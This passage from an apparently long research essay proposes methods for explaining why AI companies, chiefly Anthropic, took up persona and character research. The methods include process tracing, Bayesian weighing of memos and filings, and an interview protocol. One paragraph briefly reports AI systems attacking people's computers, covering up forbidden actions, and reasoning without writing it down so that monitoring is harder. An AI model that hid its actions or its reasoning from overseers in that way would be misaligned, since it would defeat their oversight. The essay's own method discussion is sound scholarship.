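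It is also unclear whether investors would want more work on personality. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. These customers use Claude for coding and research, among other things, and may prefer better code or lower prices to a more engaging character. The commercial view could therefore explain a rise in character research after the listing, a fall, or no change. Its supporters would need to say, before seeing the results, which kinds of character research help Anthropic's business.

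### What existing data could support now

Anyone could make a rough version of the April 2025 comparison by adding a persona category to the public conference data, then separating company authors from outsiders, and newcomers from people who had published before. The dates preprints first appeared online would be more useful than conference dates, because the three conferences each meet once a year and accept papers months after researchers write them.

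The design based on the opening of GPT-4o fine-tuning is the better one to try first, because the date is precise, the papers state which models were trained, and research on open-weight models provides a comparison group. A study of every safety group active in 2023 is also possible with public sources, though someone would have to read each group's output and decide what counts as persona work. The funding design has to wait until funders release their scores for all applicants, including those they rejected.

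Nobody can yet measure how the stricter chatbot laws, the end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service or Anthropic's listing affect persona research. But researchers could record now what each company and outside group is working on, and what each explanation predicts. They will need those records because several of the changes come too close together to separate their effects by date alone. New York's second law and California's Adam's Law both take effect on January 1, 2027, and OpenAI's existing customers lose the ability to train new models five days later. The laws, however, put direct pressure on companies whose chatbots talk to children, while the end of fine-tuning mainly affects outsiders who relied on OpenAI's models. If persona research grows at those companies and shrinks among those outsiders, that would be some evidence that both laws and access matter.

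## What documents and interviews could show

Even a perfect comparison between companies and outsiders would not show people's motives. If companies took up personas because of the GPT-4o rollback, their managers may have wanted to protect users, avoid lawsuits or keep subscribers. Finding out which would require reconstructing particular decisions from documents written at the time and interviews with the people involved.

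Political scientists call this process tracing and use it to explain events that happened only once, such as the start of a war. They work out which steps each explanation implies, then look for evidence of those steps in documents and testimony.

### Two tests for one decision

Stephen Van Evera described the standard tests for explanations in a 1997 guide for political science students. An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out. For example, a murder suspect who was abroad that day didn't fire the gun, but being in town proves little because thousands of other people were too. Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for an explanation. A suspect seen standing over the body with a smoking gun is almost certainly guilty, but murderers are rarely seen that way, so failing the test does little to clear a suspect.

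We could apply both tests to Anthropic's decision to train Claude 3's character, which the company must have made before releasing the model in March 2024.

The commercial explanation can be true only if someone with the power to approve or block the work expected it to help sell Claude. Checking a necessary condition like this is called a hoop test. If complete records showed that these people never discussed customers, revenue or competitors, we should reject the commercial explanation for this decision. Finding such discussions would only weakly support it, because somebody at a company that sells a chatbot will nearly always mention customers.

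A memo written before the release would strongly support the belief explanation if it showed that managers rejected a personality users preferred on the grounds that rewarding it would make Claude a dishonest sort of character. Their argument would have to depend on what kind of thing a language model is. If they rejected a flattering personality only because flattery harms people, that would show they cared about users, but someone who thinks of AI as a maximizer can care about users just as much.

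The commercial explanation could have a smoking gun too, such as a plan to end the character work if it failed to increase subscriptions.

### Which records are hardest to reshape

People tend to revise their account of a decision once they know how it turned out. The table ranks records by how hard they are to revise in this way, starting with the hardest.

| Source | What protects or exposes it | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
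|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and hiring records | Payroll, contracts and computing bills leave copies in several places | When character work got money and staff, and which projects lost them | They rarely include reasons |
| Rejected proposals | Few people bother to rewrite a plan that lost | What else the company could have funded | Managers often reject ideas in conversation |
| Dated memos and messages | Recipients keep copies | Reasons people gave before they knew the result | The writer may have picked reasons that would persuade a boss |
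| Securities filings | Every version stays public, and false statements carry legal risk | What the company expects to make or lose money | Lawyers help draft them, often long after the decision |
| Public posts | The company chooses what to publish and can edit it later | The reasons it wants outsiders to hear | The readers include customers, recruits and regulators |
| Later recollection | Memories change without anyone intending it | Conversations that nobody wrote down | Hindsight, loyalty and forgetting |

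The records that are hardest to alter afterward usually contain the least about motives. A payroll entry can show that a company hired its first character researcher in a certain month, but not why. Investigators would do best to date the decision from budgets and contracts, then look for memos written before that date.

Secondhand accounts can also introduce errors. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *How Anthropic Builds Claude's Personality* that Anthropic asks people to write sample messages and replies that show the traits it wants. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude wrote them. Anthropic may have changed its method, or the reporter may have misunderstood. A dated training plan would show which.

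### Safety and character in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares has to tell investors what could make or lose it money, so its prospectus is a good place to check whether it treats safety or character as a commercial asset. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19.

On the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its status as a public benefit corporation as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. This legal form requires the company to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The term "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the document, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

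But several of the passages that commentators have quoted present safety as a cost or a danger to the business. Anthropic warns that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*), and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic thinks safety is bad for business overall, because companies list nearly every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one.

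After reading the prospectus closely, TheZvi concludes that Anthropic wants credit for a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, someone who read only the prospectus would underestimate the company's noncommercial motives. Its public essays could lead readers to overestimate those motives.

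According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a commentator's blog, Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month, and listed this among its risks. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei publicly cited the delay as part of his case for slowing AI development. Lying to investors carries legal risk, which makes it more believable that Anthropic did delay something. But nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and the filing can't show how much of the motive was safety.

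The passage most relevant to character describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for Anthropic, because people who use Claude on their own go on to recommend it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). If users who like Claude can bring in their employers, commercial incentives may help explain why Anthropic does so much work on character even though Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT. However, the passage attributes the recommendations to "Claude's value", which could just as easily mean that Claude writes good code as that it is pleasant to talk to.

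Anthropic also tells investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. This gives it a financial reason to study how training changes a model's behavior in unexpected ways. But Anthropic filed the prospectus more than two years after it trained Claude 3's character, so even if the prospectus said openly that a model's character attracts customers, that would be weak evidence of why the character work began.

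### A worked example with invented probabilities

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much more a private memo should count than a public statement. Suppose that either changed beliefs or commercial incentives explain a company's decision, but not both, and that we think the two explanations are equally likely.

The first piece of evidence is a public statement of principle. In May 2025, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, told reporters that people don't generally think well of others who are just trying to engage them. A company that believed character was important would probably say something like this, but so would a company that wanted to attract customers. The assumed probabilities are 0.9 for the first company and 0.7 for the second.

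The second is a memo in which a company rejects a profitable alternative on conceptual grounds. Let its probability be 0.4 under the belief explanation, because most companies that hold the belief would never write one. Under the commercial explanation, let it be 0.05, because a company that cares about revenue has little reason to turn it down.

| Evidence | Probability if belief drove the decision | Probability if commerce did | Ratio | Probability of the belief explanation afterward |
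|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 50% |
| Public statement | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Memo | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 91% |

The last figure comes from:

(0.5625 × 0.4) / (0.5625 × 0.4 + 0.4375 × 0.05) = 0.91

If a thorough search found no such memo, the probability would fall only from 56% to 45%, because we didn't strongly expect a memo under either explanation.

Repetition can make public statements look like stronger evidence than they are. Five independent statements would raise the probability from 50% to 78%. But if a company's staff repeat one agreed message in five interviews, we learn little more than we did from the first interview.

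The memo is also less convincing if the company chooses which documents to release. Suppose ten managers each wrote a memo about the decision, and each memo independently had the same probabilities as above of rejecting the profitable option on conceptual grounds. The chance that at least one memo rejected it on those grounds is 99% under the belief explanation and 40% under the commercial one. If the company releases only that memo, the probability of the belief explanation rises only to 76%, rather than 91%. Investigators therefore need to see the whole file, or at least know how many memos it contains.

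Finally, turning down revenue is informative only if it costs the company something. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. If investors reward restraint, a company that cares only about its share price may show restraint too.

### A motive missing from the calculation

The example assumed that one of two explanations was true. A recent account from Anthropic shows why that assumption is risky.

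Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

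Part of the reason was that translating a model's internal activity into text is going better than giving a complete account of its mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Another reason was that safety staff need such tools now. Developers can catch some bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

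The incident explanation covers the last of these reasons, although the incidents involved hacking, not flattery or emotional dependence. Tractability is close to the explanation that researchers study what they can run experiments on. But that explanation was mainly about outsiders gaining access to models, and Anthropic's team already had access to Claude.

The four explanations leave out how soon researchers expect their work to matter. A team that expects its work to matter within 18 months will choose different projects from one that plans for the next decade, even if both have the same beliefs about agency and the same customers. A short time limit could also lead researchers to study personas, because they can already measure and change a model's traits.

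Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now picks problems that suit its comparative advantage and measures its progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said his thinking had been influenced by Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested, which suggests that the two companies' changes weren't independent. An interviewer should ask about both the team's criteria and the research that helped change Nanda's mind.

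The exact dates of these posts don't show when the teams made the decisions behind them. Both teams describe changes over the previous year, so the writers already knew how some of the new work had turned out.

### Why people misreport their own reasons

Interviews can fill some of these gaps, but even honest people often don't know why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviews the classic evidence. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked directly.

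In another experiment, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and then named examples of various products, including a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the average rate of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When the students explained their answers, they almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

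Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by guessing at a plausible cause, much as an observer would. A researcher who spends a year among colleagues who talk about personas may similarly credit one striking paper with persuading them, even if those colleagues influenced them more.

But choosing a research project, unlike choosing stockings, takes weeks, and people discuss it and write proposals. In 1980 the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on thoughts they were attending to, especially if asked during the task or soon after. So interviewers should ask what a researcher read, wrote and discussed before asking why they chose the project.

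Hindsight can also distort memories. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they thought had happened. Researchers who know that personas became a popular subject may remember being more confident about it in 2022 than they were. Colleagues can also disagree about the same event, as Betley and Evans do about why Betley asked his model how aligned it was.

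Employees have other reasons to be careful. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, so they would lose money if investors or customers stopped trusting the company. Former employees may hold shares too, and confidentiality agreements can bind them. In 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise not to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

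Motives are hardest to identify when researchers' sincere beliefs also suit their employer. A company that wants a likable chatbot for commercial reasons can hire people who already think character is important for safety. All of them could truthfully tell an interviewer that they do the work for safety, even though the company pays them for commercial reasons. Interviewers therefore have to ask separately why a person wanted the job and why the company created it.

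What people wrote before they were hired can help answer the first question. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a major funder of AI safety research to help design Claude's character. He had already written long reports on AI systems that seek power or hide their aims, so anyone can check what he believed before Anthropic employed him. The announcement is less independent because he showed it to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, though he writes that he speaks only for himself.

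### A protocol for interviews

A first study could interview about 60 people, twelve from each of five groups: company staff who work on character, people who have left such jobs, people who turned the work down, managers and funders who decided whether to pay for it, and researchers outside the companies. Interviewers should draw names at random from lists of authors, staff and applicants, because recommendations would mostly lead them to friends of the people who are proudest of the work.

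People who declined the work are especially useful to interview because they had the same opportunity and chose differently. If they found the case for studying personas convincing but didn't want to work for a company, belief alone doesn't explain who took the jobs.

Before the interview, each person would collect dated material such as emails, calendars and drafts. The interviewer would then go through events in order, without mentioning any of the four explanations, and ask questions like these:

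- What were you working on the month before you started, and what happened to that project?
- Which project was your second choice, and what would have made you pick it?
- What result did you expect from your first experiment on personas?
- Who argued against the work, and what did they want to do instead?
- What would have led your manager to cancel it?
- If your company had sold no chatbot, or if nobody outside OpenAI could have fine-tuned GPT-4o, what would you have done?

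The last question is the weakest, since people can only guess what would have happened. Questions about second choices and abandoned projects are better because documents can confirm the answers. When several people took part in a decision, the interviewer should talk to each of them separately.

As another check, drawing on Nisbett and Wilson's work, the interviewers could give strangers a short description of each interviewee's job and career and ask them to guess why that person took up personas. If their guesses match the interviewee's answer, that answer may still be right, but it could also be a guess.

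People who don't know the hypotheses should then sort the answers by the reason given, with a category for reasons nobody anticipated, such as Lindsey's time limit. They should work from transcripts without names or employers, although a mention of Claude will often give the company away. Two people would sort each passage, and the study would measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

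If coders agree on 80% of passages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. A low kappa would mean that the categories are too vague to support any conclusion about motives.

A different team should sort the documents without seeing the interviews. It should also write down beforehand how likely each kind of document would be if each explanation were true, so that nobody can choose the probabilities to fit what turned up. The study can then compare the reasons people give in interviews with those in their documents. Suppose 20 people credit emergent misalignment with drawing them to personas, but only six have a message or draft that mentions it from before they started. The other 14 may have heard about it in conversation or added it to the story later. Any of the 20 whose project began in 2024 probably has the order wrong, unless they were among the researchers Evans's team told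 about the experiment before publishing it.
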